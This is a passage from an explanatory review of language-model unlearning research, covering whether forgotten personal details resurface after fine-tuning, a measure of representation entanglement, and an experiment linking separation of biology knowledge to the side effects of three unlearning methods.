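The experimenters then tested whether the forgotten details would come back. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of people, whose details the model had memorised but who appeared in neither the forget nor the retain data. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the forgotten facts. The experimenters then asked each model about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times, and counted the people whose details leaked at least once.

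A large share of the forgotten email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a smaller share after SimNPO, and the smallest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precision is linked to erasing knowledge rather than hiding it in a way that fine-tuning can reverse.

There is good reason to expect such a link. If unlearning only cancels the effect of the designated weights by changing other weights, as it seems to have done when Lee and colleagues trained the wrong region, further training can undo that cancellation and expose the knowledge still stored in the designated weights. Their main comparison did not include retraining, so LACUNA adds that test.

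The results for other kinds of detail are less consistent. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its AUC was only 0.512 to 0.516. So a method can miss the true location almost completely and still produce forgetting that survives this attack. With MemFlex, which had an AUC of 0.5, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, though Boglioni and colleagues treat this as an isolated oddity.

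A simpler explanation may be that SimNPO leaked more email addresses than OracleGrad because the models could still produce more of them to begin with. After SimNPO, the smaller model still got 17.7% of the email address tokens right, compared with 1.6% after OracleGrad. On driver's licence numbers, both methods left both models below 1%, and the two methods were equally resistant. This can't explain MemFlex, which cut the smaller model's score on licence numbers to zero but still doesn't count among the resistant methods there.

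Besides being given the location, OracleGrad also uses a different loss from SimNPO, with separately tuned settings, and changes far fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues do not report the control that Lee and colleagues used, in which the same method trains a random set of weights of the same size. If OracleGrad resisted the attack just as well when confined to the wrong 15% of the weights, the location would not explain its resistance. Without that control, the link between true location and durable erasure is plausible but not established.

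The attack was also fairly mild. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, and Boglioni and colleagues don't know whether larger models forget better or whether their attack was too simple for a model of that size. The people whose details leaked after SimNPO also tended to be the ones whose details leaked after OracleGrad. For driver's licences, the two sets of people were identical, although the sets were small. Some details may be hard to remove whichever weights one edits.

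Phone numbers are only a loose stand-in for virology, because a phone number is arbitrary and cannot be worked out from the rest of what a model knows, whereas much of virology follows from ordinary biology. The experiment also supplies OracleGrad with information about where the numbers are stored. No such information exists for an ordinary model, and Boglioni and colleagues concede that dense models may not store memories in one place. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorises to particular weights or modules during training, which is roughly what SGTM and GRAM do.

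### Measuring entanglement

Knowing exactly which weights store virology knowledge might not help if the model also uses those weights for other things. How much else the model loses should therefore depend on entanglement, the degree to which the knowledge to be removed shares structure with the knowledge to be kept.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a way to measure it. They record the vector φ that a model produces for each example just before its final layer, then compare how widely the vectors spread within each set with how far apart the two sets lie:

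ES = [average of ‖φ − μ_R‖² over retain data + average of ‖φ − μ_S‖² over forget data] / ½[‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²].

Here μ_R and μ_S are the average vectors of the retain and forget data, and μ is the average over all the data. A higher score means more entanglement.

In an invented example with single numbers in place of vectors, the retain examples lie at 0 and 2 and the forget examples at 4 and 6. Each pair has a spread of 1, so the numerator is 2. The retain, forget and overall averages are 1, 5 and 3, so the denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4 and the score is 0.5. If the forget examples move to 1 and 3, so that the sets overlap, the numerator is still 2 but the denominator falls to 0.25, and the score rises to 8.

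Zhao and colleagues chose sets of 3,000 training images with low, medium and high entanglement, and made image classifiers forget each set. Every unlearning method did worse on the highly entangled images. The decline was largest for methods that teach the model wrong labels, probably because a wrong label for one image also spreads to similar images the model should keep.

But these experiments kept the model the same and changed only the images to be forgotten, which could differ in ways other than entanglement. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning is also harder when a model has memorised the images individually. Isolating the effect of entanglement requires keeping the data fixed and varying the model.

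### Six models with different degrees of separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt set the degree of separation in advance using SGTM, the method that steers what a model learns from labelled text into designated weights. They copied the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, training six models with 254 million weights each on the same articles, with biology as the subject to forget. The models used SGTM for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, and ordinary training always came first. Mixing the two throughout would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages, because of the absorption effect that Cloud and colleagues described.

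Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they never deleted the designated weights. They used SGTM only to produce models in which biology was more or less separate from everything else, and gave the unlearning methods no information about how each model had been trained.

To check the separation, they took 1,024 passages on each subject and averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each passage. They compared the resulting clouds of points with three measures. The first was Zhao and colleagues' score. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance between the clouds' averages after a transformation that makes differences in shape count too. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto many random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

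By all three scores, biology became more separated from the other subjects as the share of SGTM rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two clusters, a more entangled one at 40% and below and a more separated one at 60% and above.

As a control, Wybitul and colleagues also measured the distance between articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment and articles on unrelated subjects, two groups that SGTM had treated alike. These groups also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the unrelated subjects did. The researchers suspect that the medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology, which the designated weights absorbed.

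### The cost of forgetting

Three unlearning methods were then used on all six models to try to remove their knowledge of biology. WGA raises the error on biology text while lowering it on other text. RMU scrambles one layer's activations, as before. WDR trains only on the retain data, which is text covering knowledge the model should keep, while pushing all the weights as far as it can from their original values. The theory is that the model will lose whatever the retain data doesn't protect.

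With any method, a stronger setting makes the model forget more but also does more damage. Wybitul and colleagues therefore ran each method at four to six settings, with five repetitions, and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. They chose the point where the error on biology text had risen by 0.4 nats, meaning the model's typical probability for the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

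| Method | Cost to other text in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | none; the models fall into the same two clusters |
| WDR | about 1.3 times | the margins of error overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times | the 20% model does as well as the separated ones |

Separation reduced the damage to other text for every method, and this consistency is more convincing than any of the ratios. The ratios also don't show how large the damage was. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to other text as WDR, so reducing RMU's damage by three quarters prevents less harm than reducing WDR's by about one quarter. Separation therefore matters less for RMU in practice, because RMU hardly affects unrelated text even without it.

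Subjects close to biology are the harder case, because unlearning damages them most and none of the methods trained on them. On these subjects, WGA again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. WDR gave the expected order, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order. So the experiment doesn't show that separation protects medicine and chemistry when RMU is used, and developers have used RMU on hazardous knowledge more than the other two methods.

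The clustering also weakens the evidence because two clusters allow something closer to a comparison between two kinds of model. Six evenly spaced degrees of separation could have shown the damage from removal falling step by step. The 20% model is an awkward exception, because all three scores place it with the entangled models.

### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. SGTM changes how a model trains, and may change other things about it.

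Location is the most obvious candidate explanation for why removing biology does less harm in the separated models. SGTM is designed to concentrate a subject in a few weights, here one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer. Biology in these models is therefore both more distinct from other subjects and confined to fewer weights, and either difference might be the reason. A gradient that reduces performance on biology might fall mostly on the designated weights, even though the unlearning method isn't given their location. Measuring which weights each unlearning method changed, as LACUNA does, would help to separate the two explanations.

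The models may also have learned biology to different degrees. When SGTM is on, biology articles can train only a small part of the network, and shallow knowledge might be easier to disturb. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point because those starting points differed, but an extra 0.4 nats of error may not mean the same loss of knowledge in each.

Still, the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, which rules out the main alternative explanations for the earlier results. Together with Zhao and colleagues' results on images, this makes it quite likely that entanglement is one cause of unlearning's side effects.

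Developers can't make much practical use of this result yet. Making a model more separable required SGTM during pretraining, and a developer who has used SGTM could delete the designated weights instead of unlearning. An entanglement score might be more useful for predicting side effects, since anyone can calculate one for a finished model in a few minutes. But its absolute values can't be compared between pairs of subjects, so a developer couldn't use it to judge whether removing virology would cause more side effects than removing cybersecurity. Nor has anyone tested whether the score predicts side effects across ordinary models.

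The experiment also measured only prediction error on Wikipedia articles. It did not include questions about hazardous procedures or retraining after the unlearning. Small side effects do not indicate that forgetting will last, since RMU had the smallest side effects of the three methods here, yet the forgetting it produces fades quickly under fine-tuning.
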